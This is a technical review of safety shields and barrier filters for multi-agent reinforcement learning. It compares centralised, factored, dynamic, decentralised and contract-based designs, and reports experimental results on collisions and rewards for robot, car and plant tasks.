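The safety game used for a single agent also works for a team if each move is a joint action. The shield can then let one robot roll 0.8 metres only if the other waits. But the game grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the shield has to compare all the agents' choices before they act. Most later designs are meant to remove one or both of these problems.

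### One shield for the team, or one for each region

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) presented the first shields for learning teams. In its example, a blue and an orange agent move along a corridor of six cells. The abstraction records only the distance between them, which is enough to predict a collision. Suppose blue is directly to the left of orange. If blue stayed and orange moved left, they would collide, so the centralised shield makes orange stay too and deducts a point from its reward. This shield changes as few agents' actions as possible when it corrects a joint action, but that rule does not always determine which agent gives way. Here, moving blue to the left would also prevent the collision by changing one action.

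ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a centralised shield for more than two agents on their test maps. They therefore also used factored shields, which divide the map into regions with one shield each. A shield covers the agents in its region, up to a fixed number. In the corridor, one shield covers cells 1 to 3 and another covers cells 4 to 6. An agent can move from cell 4 to cell 3 only if the second shield lets it leave and the first lets it enter. If either shield blocks the move, the agent stays where it is. Each shield must therefore keep other agents out of a departing agent's cell for one more step, in case that agent has to stay.

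The first tests used four grid maps, on which two agents had to reach their targets. Arriving earned 100 points, each move cost 1 and a collision between the agents cost 30. The agents used CQ-learning, an algorithm in which they take each other into account only where they have come into conflict. The table gives the average reward after training:

| Map | No shield | Centralised shield | Factored shield |
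|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

Agents without a shield still collided occasionally on every map, while shielded agents never did. The paper concludes that shielding does not compromise the learned policies. The results for the centralised shield support this, but on the MIT map, agents with the factored shield earned about half as much reward as those with the centralised one, although they took almost the same number of steps.

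In two further tasks, four agents crossed an open area, with positions rounded to a grid. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded teams had about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other. Teams with factored shields had none, but they received less reward in the second task.

### Shields that merge and split

The caution at the borders between regions can delay agents. Suppose two agents in the corridor are moving right, one in cell 3 and the other behind it in cell 2. They can safely move together, but the first shield has no information about whether the second will admit the agent in front, so it makes the agent behind wait.

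*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) replaced the fixed regions with shields that follow the agents. Each shield covers the states that its agents can reach within the next $k$ steps. At every step, the algorithm groups agents by position, and agents in the same group share a shield. A shared shield accounts for the upcoming move of the agent in front, so it lets the other follow. When the agents separate, their shield splits again, which keeps each game small. If the whole team gathers in one place, all the shields merge into a centralised one, and the game is no longer smaller than under centralised shielding.

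On grid maps with four agents, both factored and dynamic shields prevented all collisions during training. Teams with dynamic shields earned more and needed fewer steps. Xiao and colleagues then used a simulator in which agents have momentum and need room to brake. In the "spread" task the agents go to separate targets, and in the "adversary" task some agents try to mislead others about the target. The comparison included a barrier filter, built with the obstacle barriers of Cai and colleagues, and a plain penalty for collisions. All three used the learning algorithm MADDPG. The table gives average rewards, with the average number of collisions in brackets for the penalty:

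| Task | Agents | Dynamic shield | Barrier filter | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 4 | −77 | −75 | −84 (1.3) |
| Spread | 8 | −112 | −118 | −119 (10.0) |
| Spread | 12 | −129 | −138 | −141 (38.2) |
| Adversary | 4 | −25 | −23 | −30 (1.1) |
| Adversary | 8 | −1 | −2 | −5 (6.8) |
| Adversary | 12 | 21 | 18 | 16 (43.5) |

Neither the shield nor the barrier filter allowed a collision. The barrier filter did slightly better with four agents and the shield with eight and twelve. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the shield remains less restrictive as teams grow, but the evidence is weak because none of the differences exceeds the spread they report between test runs, and they tried only one barrier design.

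Their safety proof also has a gap. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, object that looking $k$ steps ahead does not guarantee safety forever. The proof covers the steps until the algorithm recomputes a shield but does not show that a safe action still exists at that point. The car on the grid had the same problem when its shield looked only two steps ahead. The zero collisions in the table are therefore an experimental result that the proof does not guarantee.

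Xiao and colleagues also tested their shields without a model given in advance. The agents first collected experience to train a small neural network that predicts their next positions, and the shields used its predictions. The safety rate stayed above 90% with four and eight agents. This rate is measured over time steps rather than whole runs, so a rate of 95% would mean a collision in one step out of 20. (The paper's formula counts the steps with collisions, so the reported rate is presumably its complement.) They acknowledge that they do not deal with prediction errors that build up over several steps.

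### Local masks without communication

Agents that cannot communicate need a separate action mask each, and every combination of permitted actions must be safe. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show what this can cost with a small example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the joint action $(1,1)$ is unsafe. The best reward comes from $(1,0)$. A centralised shield permits all three safe pairs:

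$$\{(0,0),\ (1,0),\ (0,1)\}.$$

Now suppose each agent's mask may contain only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does. Action 1 is excluded from both masks, because the other agent might also choose 1. Each mask then contains only 0, so the team can never choose $(1,0)$.

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a less restrictive method that splits a centralised shield. As Adalat and colleagues describe it, the algorithm picks one safe joint action for each situation, then adds actions to the agents' masks one at a time, keeping each addition only if every resulting combination is safe. In the example, it could start with $(0,0)$ and add 1 to the first agent's mask, since $(1,0)$ is also safe. It could not then add 1 to the second agent's mask, because this would allow $(1,1)$. The masks are now $\{0,1\}$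 and $\{0\}$, so the team can choose the best action after all. Had the algorithm started with the second agent, it would have kept $(0,1)$ and lost $(1,0)$, because any pair of masks that allows both also allows $(1,1)$.

The agents must also be able to tell which masks apply. Suppose the first agent may accelerate only if the second braked at the previous step. If the first agent cannot observe whether the second braked, it cannot choose the right mask without communication. The algorithm therefore adds an action only if each agent can still work out the shield's next state by itself.

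In several tasks, agents with these decentralised shields performed about as well as agents with centralised ones. On a research poster, Melcer (2024) reports that shielded agents had no collisions during training or evaluation in grid worlds, including one in which agents have momentum, while unshielded agents had thousands during training.

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) point out that earlier multi-agent shields required all agents to observe the same information. Their paper, *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, addresses environments in which they do not. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) continues this line of research.

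In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis go further by learning the shield without a supplied model or safety rule. Their method is for cooperative agents that observe the whole state, and its guarantee is weaker. In his summary of this research, *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments*, Melcer claims complete prevention of violations only for environments with a model. Without one, the aim is to make the agents as safe as possible.

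### Relying on guarantees in a fixed order

Melcer's 2022 algorithm splits a centralised shield, which may itself be too large to compute. Brorholt and colleagues compute the local shields directly, each from the few variables its agent observes. Their main example is a platoon of ten cars. The leader drives partly at random, and the other nine choose an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s² every second. Each of the nine observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them, which must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. Two cars that collide stop and can no longer be controlled.

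The obvious local rule for each car is to keep a safe gap to the car in front, which a car in the middle cannot guarantee on its own. If the car behind rams it, the middle car stops and can no longer avoid the car in front, which may reverse. No local shield exists for the middle car, and letting it observe the car behind would not help, because it still could not prevent the ramming.

The last car has no car behind it, so the designer can compute its shield without assuming that nothing will hit it from behind. This shield guarantees that the last car will not hit the car in front, and the designer relies on that guarantee when computing the front car's shield. The designer repeats this step for each car up to the one behind the leader.

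This is assume-guarantee reasoning, an established way to prove a large system correct from proofs about its parts. If $\langle A\rangle\, i\, \langle G\rangle$ means that agent $i$'s shield guarantees $G$ as long as $A$ holds, the designer has to establish

$$\langle\text{true}\rangle\,1\,\langle\varphi_1\rangle,\qquad \langle\varphi_1\rangle\,2\,\langle\varphi_2\rangle,\qquad\dots,\qquad \langle\varphi_1\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi_{n-1}\rangle\,n\,\langle\varphi_n\rangle.$$

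For each agent, the algorithm removes from the model everything the earlier guarantees exclude, then solves an ordinary safety game in that agent's own variables. It counts an observation as safe only if every joint state that fits the observation is safe. Brorholt and colleagues prove that the local shields together enforce all the rules, provided they allow at least one joint action in every state. The agents do not communicate at run time, because the algorithm has already assigned each agent's responsibilities.

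The fixed order prevents circular arguments in which two agents are each safe only because the other is. It also means the first agent cannot rely on any other agent. The designer has to find suitable local rules by hand, which the paper calls "an art".

The shields also make learning easier. They rule out collisions, so each car's future no longer depends on the car behind, only on the car in front. The agents can therefore learn one after another, starting with the car directly behind the leader, and each learns in traffic that behaves as it will after deployment. Brorholt and colleagues call this cascading learning. Each agent minimises its own cost, so the result may not be the best for the team. The paper proves that if each agent finds a unique optimum, the policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no change can help one agent without hurting another.

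Each car in the platoon tries to minimise the sum of its gaps over 100 seconds. The total for all nine cars was 71,871 when they acted at random and 26,435 after cascading learning, or average gaps of about 80 and 29 metres. A single shielded policy that chose all nine actions hardly improved on random behaviour. MAPPO, a leading multi-agent algorithm, reached 16,854 in its best run without a shield. The cars achieved this by driving very close together, and some crashed. Many MAPPO runs still violated the safety rule after training.

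The second test, a chemical plant, has a less regular structure. Ten production units pass material to one another and finally to two groups of consumers. No tank may overflow, and the two units that supply the consumers may not run dry. The ninth unit's only outside supplier cannot always meet the demand, so the unit's shield has to assume that the units upstream will not run dry either. The designer therefore requires that no unit run dry. The guarantees are established downstream from the first three units, and learning proceeds in the opposite direction, starting with the last two. Cascading learning reached a cost of 172, compared with 292 for one shielded policy that controlled the whole plant and 291 for the best unshielded MAPPO policy.

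### Contracts in which agents rely on each other

A fixed order does not suit every team. If two robots carry a plank, neither can guarantee that the plank stays level without relying on the other. Adalat and colleagues allow such mutual assumptions. Their contracts give each agent an obligation, which is a local rule in the safety fragment of LTL. Together, the obligations must imply the team's safety rule. In the two-agent example, the second agent's obligation could be to always choose 0, which would allow the first agent to choose 1.

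To certify a contract, the algorithm solves a safety game in which each state $x$ records the state of the environment and of every obligation. It looks for the largest set $W$ such that, for every state $x$ in $W$, no obligation is broken and there are nonempty action masks $R^1,\dots,R^n$ with

$$\mathrm{Post}(x,a)\subseteq W\quad\text{for every } a\in R^1\times\dots\times R^n.$$

Here $\mathrm{Post}(x,a)$ contains the possible next states after joint action $a$. The algorithm certifies the contract if the starting state is in $W$.

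Mutual reliance is harmless here because the algorithm checks all the obligations together at each step. They all hold at the start, and the masks allow only combinations of actions that preserve them, so by induction they hold for the whole run. For the two robots, both ends start level, and every permitted pair of movements keeps them level.

Each mask may contain a single action, so one safe joint action is enough to satisfy the condition on the masks. Certification can therefore succeed wherever a central controller could meet the same obligations. But it does not ensure that the masks leave agents much choice, or that each agent can work out its own mask from what it observes. In the paper, as in Melcer's method, being able to work out the mask is a separate condition.

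Many contracts may be safe without being equally useful. If $(0,1)$ earns the most in the two-agent example, the contract should restrict the first agent instead. Before training, the algorithm lists candidate contracts and keeps those it can certify. During training, it chooses among them with a multi-armed bandit, a method for repeatedly choosing among options whose payoffs are unknown. The agents train under one contract for five or ten episodes, and the bandit records the team's average reward. It first tries every contract and from then on picks the one with the highest

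$$\hat\mu_C+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(1+\max\{1,\sum_{C'}N_{C'}\}\big)}{N_C}},$$

where $\hat\mu_C$ is the recent average reward under contract $C$, $N_C$ counts its recent trials and $\beta$ controls how much the bandit explores. For example, suppose contract A has averaged 8 points over nine trials and contract B 7.5 points in one. With $\beta=1$, their scores are 8.5 and 9.0, so the bandit tries B again. Older trials count for less, because the policies keep improving and an early score soon becomes outdated.

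The bandit cannot make the agents unsafe, because it chooses only among certified contracts and switches only between episodes. Switching in the middle of an episode could be unsafe, since the agents might already be outside the new contract's safe set. The paper proves that if the optimal safe policy fits one of the certified contracts, the best policy available under the contracts is also optimal. It does not prove that the bandit and the learning algorithm will find that policy.

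### Six environments, three without ordinary local shields

Adalat and colleagues tested their contracts in six cooperative environments. The table shows for which of them a factorised shield of the ordinary kind exists, with masks that must be safe against any action of the other agents:

| Environment | Safety rule | Ordinary factorised shield | Contracts tried | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
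| Flatland | Two trains on a single track never deadlock | Yes | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No agent tries to load food that needs more help | Yes | 4,097 | 390 |
| Car Platoon | Two following cars keep their gaps within limits | Yes | 12,001 | 22 |
| RWARE (warehouse) | No empty robot blocks one with a requested shelf | No | 1,369 | 16 |
| Connector | No agent blocks a route reserved for another | No | 4,097 | 81 |
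| Pressure Plate | The runner can always return through the doors | No | 2 | 1 |

In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. If either holder might leave its plate at any moment, the runner cannot be sure of getting back, so the conservative baseline mask keeps it out of the doorways. The certified contract requires the holders to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, which allows the runner to go through.

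The other two failures have the same cause. In Connector, an agent cannot stop a teammate from entering its reserved route, so no mask on that agent's actions can enforce the rule. In the warehouse, the empty robot and the loaded one sometimes have to make matching moves at the same step.

Where ordinary factorised shields exist, teams with contracts earned more than teams with those shields, and their rewards approached those of a shielded central policy. The paper plots the rewards from three runs per setting. The results support the claim that contracts recover coordinated behaviour, but only for teams of two or three agents. The number of possible contracts grows exponentially with team size, because every agent adds its own list of possible obligations, and the current search enumerates the candidates. In Pressure Plate only one contract passed, so that environment did not test the bandit.

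None of the 15 algorithms in the experiments uses the most relevant older method, the decomposition by Melcer and colleagues. That method doesn't require masks that are safe against every possible action of a teammate, and it can start wherever the team has a safe joint action. It might therefore have produced local shields in some of the three environments where ordinary local shields don't exist, as it does in the two-agent example.

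### Shields that only shift probabilities

A probabilistic logic shield does not forbid a risky action but makes it less likely. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the idea from single agents to teams. Each agent has a short program of logical rules that gives the probability $P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ is safe in state $s$. The shield rescales the policy as an action mask does, but with this probability in place of the 0 or 1:

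$$\pi^+(a\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}P(\text{safe}\mid s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)}.$$

Suppose a robot rolls forward with probability 0.6 and waits with probability 0.4. Rolling is safe half the time, and waiting is always safe. The shield lowers the probability of rolling to 0.43. This raises the probability of a safe step from 0.70 to 0.79, but the robot still takes an unsafe step about one time in five.

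The formula never makes a policy less safe by the program's estimate. If $p$ is the probability that an action drawn from the original policy is safe, the shielded policy is safe with probability $E[p^2]/E[p]$. This is at least $E[p]$, because a variance cannot be negative. Chatterji and Acar's guarantee for teams has the same form. In every state, each shielded agent is at least as likely to follow its rules as it would be without the shield. This guarantee is relative to the unshielded policy and holds only on average, whereas a correct factored shield rules out violations at every step. An agent gets an absolute guarantee from the probabilistic shield only if the program gives every unwanted action a safety probability of zero.

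In exchange, the shield needs only the parts of the state that matter for its rules, and the learning algorithm can use the safety estimates in its updates. The rules can also describe any desired behaviour, so most of the experiments tested cooperation in simple games rather than accident prevention. In one, called the stag hunt, two hunters earn 5 points each if both hunt a stag. Hunting a hare earns 2 points whatever the other hunter does, and hunting a stag alone loses points. Unshielded agents settled on hares and earned 1.99 points on average. A shield that ruled out hares raised the average to 5.00, as expected, since it left hunting stags as the only action.

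A version on a grid tests the method better because the agents also have to find each other and the stag. The table gives averages per training episode for two agents:

| Shield | Stags caught | Failed solo hunts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 5.5 | 14 |
| Weak: cooperate when both are near a stag | 12.8 | 14.3 | 68 |
| Strong: cooperate wherever they are | 77.3 | 11.1 | 387 |

The average probability of following the rules was 0.96 with the weak shield and 0.95 with the strong one. These probabilities are high enough to get two hunters to cooperate but would be far too low for avoiding collisions.

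Chatterji and Acar also shielded only some of the agents in a team. When the agents shared neural network parameters, the unshielded ones became more cooperative too. In a game where players pay into a common pot, this happened even when the pot returned less than the players had put in, so the unshielded agents earned less.

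## Training agents with a filter in the loop

Agents that train behind a filter don't experience the bad consequences of their unsafe proposals. If a robot may safely roll 0.5 metres and its policy proposes 0.8, the robot rolls 0.5 metres and earns the reward for 0.5. This makes exploration safe, but the policy can't learn from this reward that 0.8 metres was unsafe.

### Which action the learner records

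At each step, the policy proposes a nominal action, the filter turns it into the executed action, and the environment returns a reward and the next state. The designer has to choose which of the two actions the training program records with the reward.

Whether to record the action the policy proposed or the one the filter returned depends on the learning algorithm. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, so they need the probability the policy gave to the recorded action. If the policy proposes 0.8 metres, the filter reduces it to 0.5 and the program records 0.5, the update adjusts the probability of the wrong action. Xu and colleagues, who train with MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, therefore record the proposed action and its probability. Their filter always gives the same output for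 the same state and proposal, so the algorithm can treat it as part of the environment.

Other algorithms reuse old steps stored in a replay buffer. They train a critic, a network that predicts the total reward following an action, and adjust the policy (the "actor") towards actions that the critic rates highly. If the buffer contains only executed actions, the critic has no data on the proposals that the filter rejected, so its ratings of them are guesses.

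In 2019, Richard Cheng and three co-authors introduced barrier filters into this loop in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*. They placed a filter behind a single learning agent and used data from training to model the unknown part of the dynamics. In 2021, Cai and colleagues extended the idea to teams by combining MADDPG, an actor-critic algorithm whose critics use information about the whole team during training, with several barriers per agent that rely on locally available information.

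### When many proposals lead to one action

Suppose the best step for the robot is 0.4 metres, but its policy currently proposes 0.8. Projection turns proposals of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 metres into the same 0.5-metre step, so all three earn the same reward. Training improves a policy by making small changes that raise the reward, but here small changes leave the reward the same. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

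When actions have several components, aliasing affects only some directions. If a single barrier constraint is active, differentiating the formula for the filtered action gives

$$\frac{\partial u^*}{\partial u_{\text{nom}}}=I-\frac{L_g h^{\top}L_g h}{\|L_g h\|^2}.$$

This matrix removes any change along $L_g h$, the direction in which the filter pushes, and keeps changes at right angles to it. A drone that proposes to fly into a wall can still learn whether to drift left or right, but not whether to approach more gently. If the action has two components and two different constraints are active, as in a corner, the matrix removes every change.

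With a centralised filter, an agent can gain by proposing a more dangerous action. The speeds of the two robots on a line towards each other may add up to at most 2 m/s. If A proposes 2 m/s and B proposes 1, the filter returns 1.5 and 0.5. If A raises its proposal to 3 m/s, the filter returns 2 and 0, so A drives faster and B stops. Training that rewards A for its own progress would reinforce this behaviour. Splitting the 2 m/s limit equally prevents it, because A's limit is then 1 m/s whatever it proposes.

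### Filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to include a projection filter in training. In the first, the filter is part of the environment. The learning algorithm is unchanged, and the critic must learn the filter's effect from data. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy. The critic then evaluates only safe actions, and training backpropagates gradients through the projection using the matrix above.

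The paper proves that the best achievable reward is the same whether or not the filter is treated as part of the policy. For some algorithms, such as A2C, even the individual updates are identical. A2C uses a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates the value of states rather than actions. The algorithm evaluates an action using the rewards and states that followed, which do not depend on how the filter is treated.

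The two designs differ when the policy is deterministic and the critic rates actions. With the filter in the environment, a perfect critic would give the same rating to all proposals that the filter maps to the same action, so the policy would have no gradient to follow among them. A real critic is approximate, and its errors may leave a gradient that leads back to the safe actions. With the filter in the policy, the filter's Jacobian matrix removes the gradient in that direction exactly, at every update in which the filter intervenes.

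Experiments by Markgraf and colleagues support this analysis. They trained agents with A2C and with TD3, which has a deterministic policy, to balance a pendulum, balance a quadrotor, steer a point past obstacles and manage a building's energy use. With A2C, the two designs performed identically. With TD3, putting the filter in the environment worked clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where putting it in the policy worked slightly better. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged.

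A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes, for example

$$w\,\|u_{\text{nom}}-u_{\text{safe}}\|^2.$$

With $w=1$, the penalty is 0.09 points for proposing 0.8 metres and 0.01 for proposing 0.6, so the policy again has a gradient to follow. In principle, the penalty does not change the best behaviour, since a policy can avoid it by proposing the corrected action itself. In practice, large weights greatly reduced TD3's performance on the pendulum, and penalties slightly reduced A2C's performance in the obstacle task, where the shortest path runs along the edge of the safe set.

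If the filter is part of the policy, a reward penalty cannot restore the missing gradient, because the matrix then erases it. The designer can instead add the distance between the proposed and filtered actions to the policy's loss, which pulls proposals to the edge of the safe set but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts all future penalties, which can also lead the policy into the set's interior. With the better remedy, TD3 matched or outperformed the version with a penalty and the filter in the environment, although training took 3 to 12 times as long. The experiments all used a single agent, so they did not test the effect in which one robot gains by pushing another aside.

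### Masking instead of projecting

A shield that masks actions avoids aliasing because the agent chooses only among allowed actions. If the mask removes the 0.8-metre step, the policy chooses between 0.4 metres and waiting, and each has its own outcome and reward. A shield that replaces actions causes aliasing. If it turns every forbidden step into waiting, the learner sees the same result for all of them.

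Another limitation of masking is that the update does not change the policy's original preference for an action in the state where it is masked, because the action has probability zero there. After training, the policy may prefer that action as strongly as it did at the start, and removing the mask would expose that preference.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three kinds of intervention on an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that had to stabilise itself. Replacement, which is comparatively simple to build, performed best, although one might expect masking to train better agents. Adding a penalty for each intervention improved training. Two balancing tasks with a single agent are a narrow basis for choosing a method for teams, but they show that aliasing need not determine which method performs best, particularly when a penalty counteracts it.

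### What the best filtered policy can achieve

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI) proves that a filter does not limit how well an agent can eventually perform if the filter is permissive enough, contrary to what many researchers assume. The paper's perfect filter changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest safe set.

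The perfect filter passes every action of an already safe policy unchanged, so that policy earns the same reward with or without the filter. The best filtered policy is therefore at least as good as the best safe policy. It cannot be better, because every filtered policy executes only safe actions. If a trained policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum behind the filter, the theorem also guarantees that the actions it executes are within $\varepsilon$ of the safe optimum. Hsu and colleagues made the same point about ideal filters, and the newer paper adds that an algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges behind the filter.

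Oh and colleagues conclude that designers should train and deploy agents with the most permissive filter they have. Their theorem requires that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts inside the largest safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, rewards and filter do not change over time. The same filter must stay in place after training. In experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated single-agent tasks, the filtered agents never violated a constraint, and they matched or exceeded the final performance of unfiltered ones.

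The shield for the braking car on the grid is a perfect filter for its finite model, but most barrier filters are not perfect because they also limit how fast the margin may shrink. For example, a small $\alpha$ made the braking car slow down long before it had to, and training behind such a filter cannot produce a policy that brakes later. Splitting a joint constraint into fixed shares also excludes safe actions. A filter that changes during training, such as when a bandit switches between contracts, does not meet the conditions either.

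For teams, the theorem covers only a learner that treats the team as one agent with a joint action. It does not cover agents that learn separately, because the dynamics each agent faces change as the others learn.

Aliasing can keep a gradient method with neural networks from reaching the optimum. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes what an algorithm reaches if it converges to the optimum.

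### The barrier as a reward

Xu and colleagues use their backup-horizon CBF, which predicts every car braking to a standstill, at several stages of a policy's training. At first they use it only as a reward, without a filter. Let $B_e$ be the smallest margin along the prediction for constraint $e$. For each proposed joint action, the program calculates by how much it satisfies the barrier condition:

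$$\mu_e = B_e(x_{k+1})-(1-\lambda)\max\big(B_e(x_k),0\big).$$

A negative $\mu_e$ reduces the reward, and a positive one leaves it unchanged. Suppose two cars have a predicted margin of 3 metres, their proposed actions would reduce it to 1.9, and $\lambda=0.2$. The condition requires at least 2.4 metres, so $\mu_e$ is −0.5. The program divides this by 2.8 metres, the most that the margin between two cars can shrink in one step at the speed limit, so each car loses 0.18 points. The program counts only the worst violation of each type (left lane boundary, right lane boundary and other cars) and caps each deduction at 1 point.

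This reward responds as soon as braking would no longer prevent a collision, whereas a collision penalty applies only when the collision happens. Once $B_e$ is negative, the maximum in the formula is zero, so the deduction depends on how negative the next margin is. A car that can no longer brake in time therefore still gets a higher reward for steering towards recovery.

For each of three safety rewards, the researchers trained five policies on the roundabout and five on the intersection, then ran them all without a filter on both maps. The time-to-collision reward is a common heuristic that penalises a car if it would soon hit another at constant velocity or is close to a lane boundary. The one-step reward uses the same margins as the backup-horizon reward but looks only one step ahead.

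| Safety reward | Collisions per km, training map | Collisions per km, other map | Cars reaching their exits per second, training map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 | 1.08 |
| One-step barrier | 0.71 | 1.61 | 1.03 |
| Backup-horizon barrier | 0.05 | 0.59 | 1.05 |

On the training map, nearly all of the improvement came from the longer prediction, since the one-step barrier did little better than the heuristic. The safe behaviour that policies learned there did not carry over to the other map, where even the best policies crashed more than once every two kilometres.

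### Fine-tuning behind a filter

A policy can adapt to a new map by training on it, but without a filter it learns to avoid collisions from the ones it has during training. Xu and colleagues took ten unsafe policies from an early stage of training with the time-to-collision reward and trained each on both maps for another 100 rounds, this time with a filter between the policy and the cars. They also subtracted an intervention penalty from the reward, proportional to how much the filter changed a car's next speed and steering angle.

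The table compares collisions during this fine-tuning with those of the resulting policies when they drove without a filter:

| Fine-tuning method | Collisions per km during fine-tuning | Collisions per km afterwards, without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, time-to-collision reward | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| Best one-step barrier filter | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Earlier backup CBF | 0 | 0.07 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0.04 |
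| Backup-horizon CBF | 0 | 0.04 |

Without a filter, the policies had 0.89 collisions per kilometre before fine-tuning, and training behind the backup-horizon CBF removed 95% of them. The run-time comparison of filters measured 1.39 for the same policies, but in shorter runs. Most of the improvement came within the first 40 rounds. The number of cars reaching their exits also rose, from 0.86 to 1.02 per second, so the drop in collisions did not come from cars stopping.

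Fine-tuning with the backup-horizon reward and no filter made the policies about as safe, but they had 0.96 collisions per kilometre during training. The filter's advantage in this experiment was therefore that training with it caused no collisions. The fine-tuned policies also depended less on the filter. It changed 6.1% of their actions, compared with 13.7% before fine-tuning, and switched cars to full braking 0.23 times per 1,000 agent-steps instead of 3.1.

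All the filtered runs included the intervention penalty, so the experiment does not separate the penalty's effect from the filter's. The research on aliasing suggests that the penalty is important, because without it a policy has little reason to stop proposing actions that the filter will correct.

### Filtered policies and human drivers

Xu and colleagues then compared their policies with human drivers filmed by a drone at the same German roundabout. They chose periods with only cars and vans on the road, which contained 1,264 vehicles and 115 kilometres of driving. In the simulation, each vehicle started with the position and speed it had when it entered the recording, and a filtered policy drove it along the human driver's route.

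No simulated vehicle collided or touched a lane boundary. The median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, and the share of vehicles that stopped before entering the ring fell from 13.8% to 2.0%. But the ride was much rougher. Median jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 3.66 m/s³ with the policies and 0.94 m/s³ with the human drivers. Neither the reward nor the filter penalises jerk.

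About 90% of the time saved came from the approach to the ring. Human drivers had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a circulating car when it was 3.9 seconds away, while the policies had the same chance at 1.4 seconds. In one scene, a human driver stopped and waited 5.4 seconds for three cars to pass. The policy drove in ahead of the first, which had to brake from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s.

The human drivers had to yield to cars already in the ring without knowing where those cars would exit. The simulated cars all broadcast their routes and cooperated, and the filter does not include right-of-way rules. The faster trips therefore show what a fully connected fleet could gain under different traffic rules, not that the policies drive better under the existing ones. The collision count is weak evidence about relative safety, since human drivers also rarely crash in 115 kilometres.

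### Taking the filter away

It would be useful for an agent to be safe without its filter, because the filter needs computing power and accurate measurements at every step, and a centralised filter also needs every agent's state. But without a filter, the best fine-tuned policies of Xu and colleagues still collided once every 25 kilometres, which is far too often for a car. The theorem by Oh and colleagues covers only policies that keep their filter.

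*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trains a single agent to do without the filter. During training, a barrier filter corrects the agent's actions, and the reward includes one penalty for proposed actions that violate the barrier condition and another for the size of the correction. The filter uses the closed-form solution for a single barrier, so the simulator needn't solve a QP at each step.

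The formula comes from continuous time, so the paper proves how much safety it loses in a simulator that advances in steps of $\Delta t$. For a point whose velocity is the action, and under some technical conditions,

$$h(q_k)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha\Delta t)^k\,h(q_0)-\frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\Delta t},$$

where $\mu(\Delta t)$ limits the error from treating the barrier as linear during one step. The last term vanishes as the steps become shorter. This theorem covers the filtered agent during training and says nothing about the agent after the filter is gone.

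The evidence for removing the filter is experimental. Yang and colleagues trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation and then ran the policy on the real machine without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs under commands that would have made an ordinary policy fail. A run-time filter is particularly hard to use on such a robot because its sensors are noisy and its onboard computer has little time for each decision.

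### Distilling the filter into the policy

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, address the same problem for teams. They train with a centralised barrier filter, then deploy policies that use only local observations, without a filter or communication. Their starting point is a failure in which three simulated robots, trained with the widely used actor-critic algorithm SAC, had no collisions with the filter on but collided in 98% of episodes without it.

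The paper identifies two causes. Aliasing makes the critic overvalue unsafe proposals whose consequences the filter prevented. The filter also keeps the agents away from near-collisions, so the training data contain almost no examples of recovering from one.

To deal with the overvalued proposals, Gadipudi and colleagues store both actions but learn only from the executed one. They use implicit Q-learning, an algorithm whose critic rates only actions in the buffer. The policy then learns to imitate the executed actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than expected.

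The training data lacks near-collisions, so the training program generates them. It places agents within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or one another, heading towards it, and uses the filter to correct the output of a simple controller that steers towards the goal. The policy network learns to reproduce the filter's output, a technique called distillation. The agents never act in these generated situations, so no collision can result.

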